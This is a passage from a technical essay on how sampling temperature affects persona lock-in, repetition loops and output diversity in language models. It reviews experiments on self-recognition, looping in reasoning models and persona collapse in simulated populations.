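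The judgements were also asymmetric. As a pirate, the model claimed a dragon's summaries as its own with probability 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed a pirate's with probability 0.30. G. suggests, but did not directly test, that only the current persona and the Assistant are readily available to the network for comparison. If so, the mixture formula, with its full set of weighted personas, overstates how many are readily available to a post-trained model.

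Predictability alone did not make the model identify a text as its own. The model had very low entropy on famous texts it had memorised, such as passages from Shakespeare, but correctly denied writing them.

### Whether models allow for the sampler

A model that could detect its sampler over-drawing probable tokens could discount them as evidence of who is speaking, but models show little sign of detecting this when asked. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) described a Gemini model that wrote a short sentence and then correctly inferred from it whether its temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a prompt for a "crazy" sentence and a low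 one after a prompt for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than that of other models classifying the same sentences.

Similarly, G. found in the authorship test that the plain Assistant claimed authorship of its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 at every temperature tested up to 1. It stopped recognising them only at temperatures of 2.5 or more.

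These tests measure what a model reports, and a network could adjust its predictions without being able to report doing so. A single sentence also contains little information about the temperature. With the five sky words, a token drawn at T = 0.5 provides on average about 0.10 nats of evidence that the temperature is 0.5 rather than 1. Fifteen such tokens would give odds of about 4 to 1, and fifty would give about 130 to 1. Over a page of text, a network could in principle detect a low temperature quite reliably.

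A model that detected unusually predictable text wouldn't necessarily correct for it. It might discount the text's typical words as evidence about the speaker, which would weaken the persona loop. But it might also predict that the text will stay unusually predictable, as a model trained to continue text normally would. The temperature would then sharpen the distribution twice. "Cloudy" has a probability of 0.40 under the original distribution and 0.58 at T = 0.5. If the model learned to predict 0.58 itself, sampling at T = 0.5 would raise the probability to 0.82. The base model's falling entropy is compatible with this second response and shows no sign of a correction.

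Post-training could teach a model either to treat its own output as evidence of who is speaking or to discount it. Ortega and colleagues proposed that models should treat their own choices as interventions, and showed that a system can learn to do this with the right training signal. G. and Lindsey suggest that a model that acts through its own output might also benefit from more deterministic predictions, which reduce the noise from sampling. The low entropy of post-trained models in chat fits that suggestion, and it would reduce the effect of temperature by leaving less variety to remove. It is unknown whether these models also discount their own tokens as evidence about the speaker.

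### Text from users and tools

In a conversation, the sampler biases only the text the model writes. The rest of the context comes from users, documents and software tools, and might dilute the feedback.

For an exact Bayesian model, neutral text, which is equally probable under every persona, would leave the odds unchanged however long it is. Only evidence for a different speaker would reduce the leading persona's weight. Suppose a base model and a user both add words to a plain text, and the model treats all the words as coming from one speaker. In the yes/no example, once A is well ahead, each word the model writes at T = 0.5 adds an average of 0.584 nats to A's log-odds, and each word from a user with B's habits subtracts 0.339. To stop A's lead from growing, the user would have to write about 1.7 words for each word the model writes, compared with one word at temperature 1.

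Real models may be easier to pull back from an entrenched persona. The persona coefficient that Yan and colleagues measured followed the proportions of a mixed list. If persona weights behave the same way, a large amount of other text would dilute them even without favouring a rival persona. Earlier evidence also disappears once it no longer fits in the context. But chat formatting marks who is speaking, so a post-trained model has less reason to take a user's words as evidence about the Assistant. G. and Lindsey found higher entropy in users' turns than in the assistant's, but they did not test long tasks in which a model's own text alternates with files and tool output.

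## Repetition loops at low temperature

A language model in a repetition loop writes the same phrase or sentence repeatedly, often until it reaches the length limit. Loops are the best-documented result of feeding a model's most likely output back to it. They are easier to count than personas because a program can find repeated wording without judging which persona the text expresses.

### How repetition reinforces itself

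Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as stuck if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times:

| Sampling rule | Texts that end in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% |
| T = 0.9 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 0.36% |
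| Unbiased sampling | 0.22% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

Adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k sampling, a common combination at the time, made loops eleven times as frequent. Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated in the context. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, and even for phrases drawn at random.

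In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on whole sentences. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from novels, plus 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each one up to 100 times in the context of a model trained on Wikipedia. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens. Further repetitions raised the probabilities again until they levelled off. For sentences that were more probable to begin with, the probabilities rose faster and reached a higher level.

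Greedy decoding often loops because it produces probable sentences. Once such a sentence is in the context, a second copy becomes more probable, and each further copy strengthens the effect. Xu and colleagues suggest that random sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences in the first place and sometimes draws a token that interrupts the copy.

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) later found the effect in much larger models. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repetitions greatly raised the probability of a sentence in every LLaMA and OPT model tested, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even strings of random tokens approached a probability of 1, whereas the earlier work by Xu and colleagues had found only a weak effect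 for such strings. Sentences that are probable to begin with may therefore have less of an advantage in large models.

The effect occurs even when only part of a sentence repeats. When the experimenters kept only two neighbouring tokens fixed and replaced all the others at random, several repetitions raised the probability of the second token from about 0 to 0.4. When other tokens separated the two, the probability rose to about 0.2, regardless of the distance. Larger models showed stronger reinforcement, which helps them follow the format of examples in a prompt.

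Once a loop has started, it lasts longer at lower temperatures. As an illustration, suppose a repeated sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 when its turn comes, and ten other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally at every step. The chance of getting through the sentence without an interruption is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, at temperature 1, 85 percent at 0.7, and 98.8 percent at 0.5. On average, the text would repeat the sentence about 80 more times at temperature 0.5, compared with about half a time at temperature 1. This calculation leaves out self-reinforcement, which would make the loop last even longer.

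### Loops without a faulty model

Repetition loops occur even when a model simulates coin flips with only two tokens. If a program restricts ada, an early OpenAI model, to "0" and "1", then after four or five identical results in a row, the model predicts the same result again with a probability close to 1. Each further flip hardly lowers the probability of an unbroken run, whereas each flip of a fair coin would halve it.

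An ideal learner would also expect a run to continue, though less confidently. Suppose it knows that a coin has some fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely, as in the coin-flip experiment by Aswadi and colleagues. After n zeros and no ones, the probability of another zero is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five zeros, this probability is 6/7, or about 0.86. It is correct for the probability to rise here, because a run of zeros is evidence that the coin is biased.

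A low temperature turns this sound inference into a loop. At temperature 1, a run of five zeros has a 6 percent chance of continuing for another 100 flips, and every run ends eventually. At T = 0.5, the sampler squares the odds of another zero after n zeros, from n + 1 to (n + 1)². The same run of five then has an 84 percent chance of continuing for another 100 flips and an 83 percent chance of never ending.

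The effect is present from the first flip. The probability that a sequence generated at T = 0.5 consists entirely of zeros is the infinite product

1/2 · 4/5 · 9/10 · 16/17 · … = π / sinh π = 0.27

The same holds for ones, so 54 percent of the sequences contain only one of the two tokens. At temperature 1 this proportion is zero. Greedy decoding always repeats the first token. The learner reasons correctly about coins and fails only to correct for the sampler. The persona argument is the same, with the speaker in place of the coin's bias.

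### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, offer a competing explanation, that models loop because their training text contains repetition. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one. They sorted the text within each of five collections by this score, split each collection into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

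To test the cause, Li and colleagues randomly hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention mechanism during training. Attention is the part of the network that draws on earlier words, so the model had fewer chances to learn to copy. As a control, they hid the same number of random words. On Wikipedia text under greedy decoding, the results were:

| Training method | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity on real text |
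|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | |

This is good evidence that learned copying causes most of the repetition. But removing the copying makes the model worse at predicting real text, because words tied to an article's subject tend to recur. A model that couldn't use their earlier appearances gave them noticeably lower probabilities.

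Fine-tuning had a similar effect on a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had a repetition score of 48 percent beforehand. Training on instructions and answers with little repetition lowered the score to 15 percent, while training on a dataset built from Wikipedia text raised it to 54 percent. Increasing model size helped less. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal.

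Li and colleagues conclude that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. This fits well with the earlier experiments. A model first learns from its training data that repeated words are likely to recur, and self-reinforcement occurs when it later applies this pattern to its own output. Yan and colleagues support the connection with a count of words in English Wikipedia, where they found that the more often a word has already appeared, the more likely it is to appear again.

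Both explanations must include the sampler. Human text contains enough repetition for a model to learn copying, yet GPT-2's unbiased samples looped about as rarely as human text. The same network looped in nearly three quarters of its texts under greedy decoding.

### Why reasoning models loop

Loops had become less common in chat models, but in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that the problem had returned in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They ran nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. For each problem they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive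 words or tokens) at least 20 times.

| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping decreased as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Most models looped more on hard problems. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51 percent of the time on the hardest third of the problems and 13 percent of the time on the easiest third. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy ones, because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

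Developers trained the two OpenThinker models, the students, to imitate the output of QwQ-32B, their teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than seven times as often, so Pipis and colleagues identify errors in learning as a key cause. These errors can explain why a student loops more than its teacher, but the coin example shows that a model without them can still loop at a low temperature.

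#### An easy step back beats a hard step forward

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which learning errors produce loops. One begins with a step that is hard to learn. Suppose that in the training text, the correct next step has probability 0.7 and going back to the beginning has probability 0.3. The student model hasn't learned which of five possible steps is correct, so it divides the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14. Going back is easy to learn, so its probability stays at 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore always goes back, even though the training text usually goes forward.

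This is the arithmetic of the six openings against one, except that the student's ignorance does the spreading instead of a persona's variety.

To test the idea, they trained small networks to find a path through a graph. The path ran from a start point to a hub with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At each step, the training examples returned to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the network tended to go back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from choosing a branch at random. When shorter branches made the correct choice easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

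#### Small errors that persist

The other mechanism can occur without a hard step. The training examples chose at random among the five branches at the hub and returned there after a wrong choice. The network learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2 for each branch, but its small errors tended to favour the same branches each time it came back to the hub. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing those branches and reached the goal in 44 percent of cases, compared with about 99 percent at the positive temperatures tested.

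Copying an earlier choice from the context can explain only part of the network's tendency to repeat it. Pipis and colleagues checked this by looking at the second most probable option, which greedy decoding never selects. It stayed the same between consecutive visits 60 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the top option. A loop can start without the model using its earlier output as evidence, whereas persona lock-in depends on the model doing so.

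#### What a higher temperature repairs

A higher temperature breaks loops but doesn't correct errors in the learned probabilities. How much this matters depends on how large the errors are. In a version of the hard-step task whose examples sometimes explored wrong branches, the network at temperature 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6. The network reached the goal 72 percent of the time within a limit that was nearly always enough for the perfect learner. In the task with small errors, the two took almost the same number of steps. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when the errors are large. The real students fit this description, since they still wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures.

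On one contest problem, Pipis and colleagues cut off a response by the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, just before its final loop, then sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from its teacher. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation contained a useful insight. At temperature 0.7, one of the student's did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. The higher temperature helped the student, but most of the difference remained.

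On another problem, the teacher seems to have picked up the loop from the student's text. The teacher escaped when it took over early, just after the student had reached a contradiction. When it took over later, after the student had repeated the same mistake several times, it fell into the same loop as the student under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the confused text in the context made the teacher behave in a confused way. By then the solution had also moved on to a different step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated text.

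### A loop that behaves like a persona

Repetition also made the real models more certain as a loop went on. To reproduce this, Pipis and colleagues added endless loops between the start and the hub to the graph task's training examples, at a rate of one in a thousand. Under greedy decoding, the probability of going back then rose towards 1 in most texts. Without the added loops, it stayed roughly constant.

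This experiment comes close to a controlled test of persona lock-in, because the training data is a known mixture of two kinds of text. Ordinary examples move from the start to the hub with probability 0.7 and return with probability 0.3, so they make a given round trip with probability 0.21. The endless loops make it with certainty. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds of being in an endless loop by 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities for an ideal learner that can't identify the correct branch:

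| Visit to the hub | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "endless loop" | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Probability of going back | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

With unbiased sampling, this learner would loop endlessly in about one text in a thousand, as often as the training data did. Greedy decoding always goes back, because going back has probability 0.30 and each branch has only 0.14, so every text enters the loop. A source with a starting weight of 0.001 takes over because it is the most predictable, just as a very predictable persona can overtake a more probable neighbour. The network's rising confidence fits this account, although the experiment did not compare that confidence with the exact Bayesian values.

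With some randomness, the takeover is less complete but still harmful. At T = 0.2, in the version without exploration, the added loops raised the average number of returns from 6 to 34 and cut the success rate from 20 to 10 percent. In the task with small persistent errors, confidence built up with one endless loop in a hundred but not with one in a thousand. At the higher rate, the average probability of the most visited branch rose from 0.21 on the first visit to the hub to 0.80 on the tenth.

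### How a loop differs from a locked-in persona

A locked-in persona limits what the text is likely to contain, but it doesn't fix the wording as a loop does. A forecaster persona with a weight of 0.9999 can still describe tomorrow's rain, next week's frost and a storm at sea without repeating a sentence. The entropy of the next token approaches zero in a loop, but in the yes/no example the next token stays uncertain even after one persona has taken over.

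Endless repetition and certain characters can both be described as approximately absorbing sets of states in a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. A language model with a limited context window is a Markov chain if the state is everything in the window. A set of states is absorbing if the process can enter it but never leave, and approximately absorbing if it leaves very rarely. If the chance of leaving is one in a million per token, for instance, 97 percent of texts that enter the set will still be in it after 30,000 tokens. A loop confines the text to a handful of states, one for each position in the repeated phrase, while a character allows it to move among a huge number.

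Greedy decoding makes the loop strictly absorbing because the context window alone determines the next token. The number of possible windows is finite, so a text that never stops must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat exactly from then on. Greedy decoding therefore can't produce endless new text, whatever the persona. But the number of possible windows is so large that this argument doesn't explain loops within 200 tokens, which must have the other causes.

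Raising the temperature late in a text is a better remedy for a repetition loop than for an entrenched persona. Only one token continues a loop at each step, so any other token interrupts it, and a higher temperature makes other tokens more likely. The model may still return to the loop, since the repeated text remains in the context. An entrenched persona can persist through many unusual tokens. In the yes/no example, persona A at a weight of 0.9999 would keep the larger weight until the text after that point contained eleven more "no" tokens than "yes" tokens.

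Loops strongly support the general claim that low temperature can trap a model in the consequences of its own output, but they are weaker evidence about speakers. Random tokens also become almost certain when repeated, and no recognisable character writes random tokens, so copying alone can explain the effect. A persona experiment at low temperature would have to exclude repetitive texts or count them separately. Otherwise researchers could mistake a loop for a speaker who has become very predictable.

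### What providers now allow

Developers have responded to loops by advising against low temperatures, and several no longer let users choose the temperature on their newer models. Pipis and colleagues note that most providers of open reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping. In its Gemini 3 prompting guide, Google Cloud strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that a lower value may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

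In 2026 Google went further by making its programming interface ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. For future generations, the interface will return an error if a request includes them. Google tells developers who want more consistent answers to write explicit rules into the system instruction instead. The same update stops users from writing the beginning of the model's reply, which had been another way to influence the rest of it.

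OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so their users can't adjust either setting.

Anthropic has restricted developers' control over sampling settings in stages. Developers could set temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped support for temperature, top-p and top-k. According to LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to different models, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request with a non-default temperature or top-p.

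Of these companies' documents, only Google Cloud's guide gives looping as a reason, and none mentions personas. When a provider fixes the temperature, users can't cause loops by lowering it, but sampling may still be biased because the provider can truncate the distribution or choose a temperature other than 1. Outside researchers also can't compare temperatures on these models, so experiments on persona lock-in depend largely on models with downloadable weights, where the researcher controls the sampling.

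## How sampling settings affect the range of personas produced

The personas in a large collection of texts are hard to count because someone has to decide which texts share a speaker. Researchers have mostly measured related quantities instead, such as the spread of answers to survey questions, the similarity of repeated self-descriptions or the number of topics a model picks. Raising the temperature usually increases variation on these measures a little, but differences in training often change it much more.

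### Survey answers at five temperatures

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, asked Phi-3 Mini, a small post-trained model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes. They ran the model without a persona, and then with a prompt to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They also ran OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from one of the groups. The main experiment, at temperature 0.9, collected 500 answers per question from each of these 21 set-ups, or about two million answers in total.

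They also compared five temperatures:

| Temperature | Variance, persona prompt | Variance, OpinionGPT | Distance from human answers, persona prompt | Distance from human answers, OpinionGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.068 | 0.104 | 0.235 | 0.223 |
| 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.230 | 0.214 |
| 0.8 | 0.073 | 0.108 | 0.224 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.198 |
| 1.0 | 0.078 | 0.112 | 0.213 | 0.192 |

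The variance is calculated with the lowest answer to a question scored as 0 and the highest as 1, so it can't exceed 0.25. Distance from human answers also runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two distributions match.

A higher temperature helped on both counts, but persona-prompted Phi-3 stayed more uniform than the human respondents at every setting. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 added 0.010 to its variance. Switching from the prompt to the fine-tuned versions added about 0.035 at any temperature, and OpinionGPT varied more at 0.6 than the prompted model did at 1.0. However, OpinionGPT often overshot, giving a group more internal disagreement than its real members have.

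At temperature 0.9, the prompted model gave the same answer all 500 times to between 6 and 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the group. The average was about 10 questions, the same as for Phi-3 with no persona, while OpinionGPT averaged 2.5. On each of these questions, the other options together probably had a probability of at most about 0.6 percent. If a single alternative had that probability, raising the temperature from 0.9 to 1.0 would increase it only to about 1 percent.

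Some of the remaining variance comes from the order of the answer options rather than from opinions. Phi-3 favoured options near the end of the list, and reversing the list moved its average answer by about 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Williams and colleagues showed each order half the time to balance this out. Mixing two sets of answers whose averages differ by 0.21 adds (0.21 / 2)², or 0.011, to the variance, as much as the whole rise from temperature 0.6 to 1.0.

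Varied answers also don't guarantee a varied population. In the real survey, groups that score high on one question tend to score high on certain others. Williams and colleagues compared these patterns with the simulated ones and found a correlation of 0.16 for persona prompts and 0.09 for OpinionGPT, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

The experiment tests only part of the persona argument. The model answered each question in a fresh context, so it had no earlier answers to use as evidence about the speaker, which the feedback loop requires. Williams and colleagues mention an alternative in which each answer is conditional on the previous ones, as in a complete questionnaire. An early answer could then shift the persona weights for the rest.

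Along with the extra variety, higher temperatures produced markedly more invalid answers (ones that matched none of the options), especially from OpinionGPT. At 0.9, 5 to 6 percent of the prompted model's answers were already invalid, as were between 5.5 and 14 percent of OpinionGPT's. In the real survey, at most 2.8 percent of any group gave no usable answer.

### Repeated self-descriptions

A more direct way to look for different speakers is to ask a model repeatedly what it is. Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, gave five small open models 21 prompts about topics such as their identity, memory and agency. Each model answered each prompt ten times at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, always in a new conversation, for 3,150 completions in all. Nucleus sampling stayed at 0.95 throughout. The averages over the five models are:

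| Temperature | Similarity in meaning | Pairs of answers that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 18.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 22.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 22.7% |

Two answers contradict each other if, for example, one describes the model as only a program and the other describes it as self-aware. A separate language model labelled the pairs, and ten human raters then judged how consistent the self-descriptions were in 80 of them. Their ratings correlated fairly strongly with the contradiction scores (−0.71) but hardly at all with similarity in meaning (0.08). The contradiction column is the better guide to how many personas there are, because two answers can use similar words while describing incompatible selves.

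Nearly all of the change happened between temperatures 0.2 and 0.7. The yes/no example from the persona argument follows the same pattern. If a share s of texts has one speaker and the rest have another, two random texts have different speakers with probability 2s(1 − s). Persona A's shares of 75, 62 and 60 percent at temperatures 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 give probabilities of 37.5, 47 and 48 percent. But almost any process that concentrates a distribution would produce this pattern, so the resemblance is weak evidence for persona inference. It mainly shows that an experiment comparing 0.7 with 1.0 would need a great many texts to find a difference.

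StableLM Zephyr was an exception to the average trend. Its contradictions fell from 16 percent at temperature 0.2 to 8 percent at 1.0, even as its answers became less similar. The six-openings example suggests one possible reason, which Prestes did not test. If noncommittal answers come in many wordings and two opposed answers come in stock phrases, a low temperature will favour the stock phrases and produce more contradictions.

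At the other extreme, the smallest model, TinyLlama, produced less similar and more contradictory responses as the temperature rose, with contradictions increasing from 19 to 34 percent. A model with 1.1 billion parameters may become incoherent at higher temperatures, and counting contradictions can't distinguish incoherence from a change of persona.

### Simulated populations that collapse

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied populations of personas whose variety should come from the prompts. They wrote 1,144 fictional profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight post-trained models answer a 44-question personality test as each person. Each persona's answers correspond to a point in a 44-dimensional space. They compared these answers with those of 2,058 Americans who had taken the same test.

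They use "persona collapse" for populations in which different profiles lead to much the same behaviour, and measure it in three ways:

- Coverage draws a ball around each human respondent, reaching to a nearby fellow respondent. It is the fraction of these balls that contain at least one simulated persona.
- Uniformity compares the gaps between personas with the gaps between random points and the nearest persona. The score is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when the personas form tight clusters.
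- Complexity estimates how many independent directions the personas vary in, from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity score | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
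| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No single measure would be enough to describe the range of personas a model produces. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, produces an even and complex population of personas, but almost all of it lies outside the region people occupy. Qwen3-4B reaches 80 percent of the human neighbourhoods, but with about half the human complexity.

As the number of personas grew from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose slowly and stayed far below the human values. Following the profiles more faithfully didn't close the gap either. In every model that ranked personas reliably by their assigned traits, personas assigned a high level of a trait scored more than six standard deviations above those assigned a low level. Personality researchers call a gap of two standard deviations huge. The models turn a label such as "high extraversion" into an extreme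 score that every persona with the label shares.

Xiao and colleagues left temperature and truncation at the providers' default values in these tests, so they did not measure the sampler's effect. Under these settings, CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option for 84 percent of its answers on the personality test, but it had the widest range of answers of any model on 131 moral dilemmas. Because the settings were the same, something about the task caused the difference, which limits how much the sampler can explain.

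Training on characters made the populations narrower. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on characters from literature, which produced CoSER-Llama-8B, lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. Similar fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56, and HER-32B, which adds reinforcement learning, has a coverage of 0.38. All the starting models were already post-trained, because Xiao and colleagues left out base models, which can't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. Their comparison therefore can't measure how much variety the first round of post-training had removed.

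### When a higher temperature adds only errors

Raising the temperature often fails to bring back any minority personas lost at low temperatures. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's texts that are plausible, from recall, the share of plausible texts it can produce. Raising the temperature always increases entropy, but nonsense also has high entropy, so only recall measures useful variety.

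Verine and colleagues compare two positions in a text. At the first, the model gives some valid tokens too little probability, and a higher temperature improves recall by evening out the distribution. At the second, the model gives a little probability to wrong tokens, and the same temperature increases it. Nearly every position in real text has wrong tokens, and they vastly outnumber the valid ones. To estimate roughly how few tokens are valid, they counted how many are needed to make up 90 percent of a strong model's probability. This was 0.03 percent of the vocabulary for programming problems and about 4 percent for stories.

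An example with personas shows how quickly texts with errors become more likely than clean ones. Suppose the first token names the speaker, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. At each of the next 200 positions, 20 good tokens share 99.5 percent of the probability equally, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.5 percent. A text is clean if it contains no nonsense tokens.

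| Temperature | Texts by B | Clean texts | Clean texts by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 99% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0% | 76% | 6.1% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 37% | 3.7% |
| 1.1 | 12% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 1.2 | 14% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

B's share of all texts keeps rising with temperature, but its share of clean texts peaks at a temperature of about 0.87 and then falls sharply, because the speaker is chosen once while the risk of nonsense arises 200 times. Counting personas with a tolerant classifier would therefore suggest that high temperature restores variety, even though a reader would find almost none of the texts usable.

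In this example, the user can avoid the trade-off by removing the nonsense tokens before changing the temperature. Each good token has a probability of about 0.05 and each nonsense token 0.0000005, so any fixed cutoff between those values separates them. At T = 1.5, B would then write 19 percent of the texts, all of them free of nonsense. With real models, a cutoff separates good tokens from errors much less accurately, because rare valid words and errors can have similarly low probabilities.

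The experiments broadly agree with the theory. In a toy task where small models wrote out multiplications, recall rose with temperature at first and later fell to zero. When models wrote stories or solved programming contest problems, recall improved little or not at all before it declined. For programs, Verine and colleagues measured recall by how much more often a model solved a problem at least once in 100 attempts than in a single attempt. Reducing the temperature generally raised precision and lowered recall on every task.

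They conclude that a model should learn broad coverage in training, after which the user can lower the temperature for precision. One of their training methods multiplies the usual penalty for each token by q^(1−α), where q is the probability that the model currently gives to the token. With α = 1.4, a token at probability 0.01 counts about six times as much as one the model is sure of. For a network that could fit its training data perfectly, the result has a simple form. The weighted penalty is smallest when q is proportional to p · q^(1−α), where p is the true probability, and therefore when

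q ∝ p^(1/α)

This is the true distribution at temperature α. Training this way builds a temperature of 1.4 into the network. It has an advantage over raising the sampling temperature afterwards, because tokens that never occur in real text have a true probability of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Raising the sampling temperature amplifies any errors the network has learned.

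The same formula covers GOLD, an existing training method with α = 0.5, which builds a temperature of 0.5 into the model. On a collection of stories, a small OLMo model trained with GOLD scored 99.3 percent for precision and 0.2 percent for recall, compared with 81.4 percent and 8.9 percent after ordinary training. Another of Verine and colleagues' methods raised recall to 12.6 percent at the same precision as ordinary training. All these scores are for unbiased sampling, at temperature 1, so a user who switched to that setting would still get very narrow output from the GOLD model.

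### Narrowness that is already there at temperature 1

Post-training might concentrate probability on the most likely outputs, much as a low temperature does, or it might favour one character outright. Either would explain why the output of chat models is so uniform even when the sampling settings don't narrow it.

The most direct comparison comes from G. and Lindsey, who gave a base model and its post-trained version eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The other seven covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions. They sampled 50 completions per prompt from both models at temperature 1 and recorded the topics. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model's most common topic appeared more often than the base model's, and its completions covered fewer distinct topics.

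Temperature can't be the cause here, since it was 1 for both models. The feedback loop is also an unlikely cause, because the post-trained model seems to settle on a topic before it writes anything. G. and Lindsey tested this by starting the answer with words such as "Haggis is". With that opening, the post-trained model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the open prompt about food than after a request to describe haggis. The base model's entropy was lower after the open prompt, presumably because it had not yet settled on a topic and the imposed opening narrowed the choice.

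Variety in topics doesn't directly measure variety in personas, because one persona could discuss twenty foods and different personas could choose the same food. Some of a base model's variety could also come from continuing a bare instruction as different kinds of text, such as a quiz, a forum thread or a lesson plan. Still, the experiment shows that post-training can remove most of the variety from a choice with many good answers.

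Discussion of this effect goes back to November 2022, when Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse is a term from image generation for a model that puts most of its probability on a few outputs. Janus described an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that repeatedly gave nearly the same answers to open questions. Janus first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of answers as the reward, but corrected the essay after learning that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. A 2023 post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, disputed that training on human feedback causes mode collapse more than other fine-tuning does.

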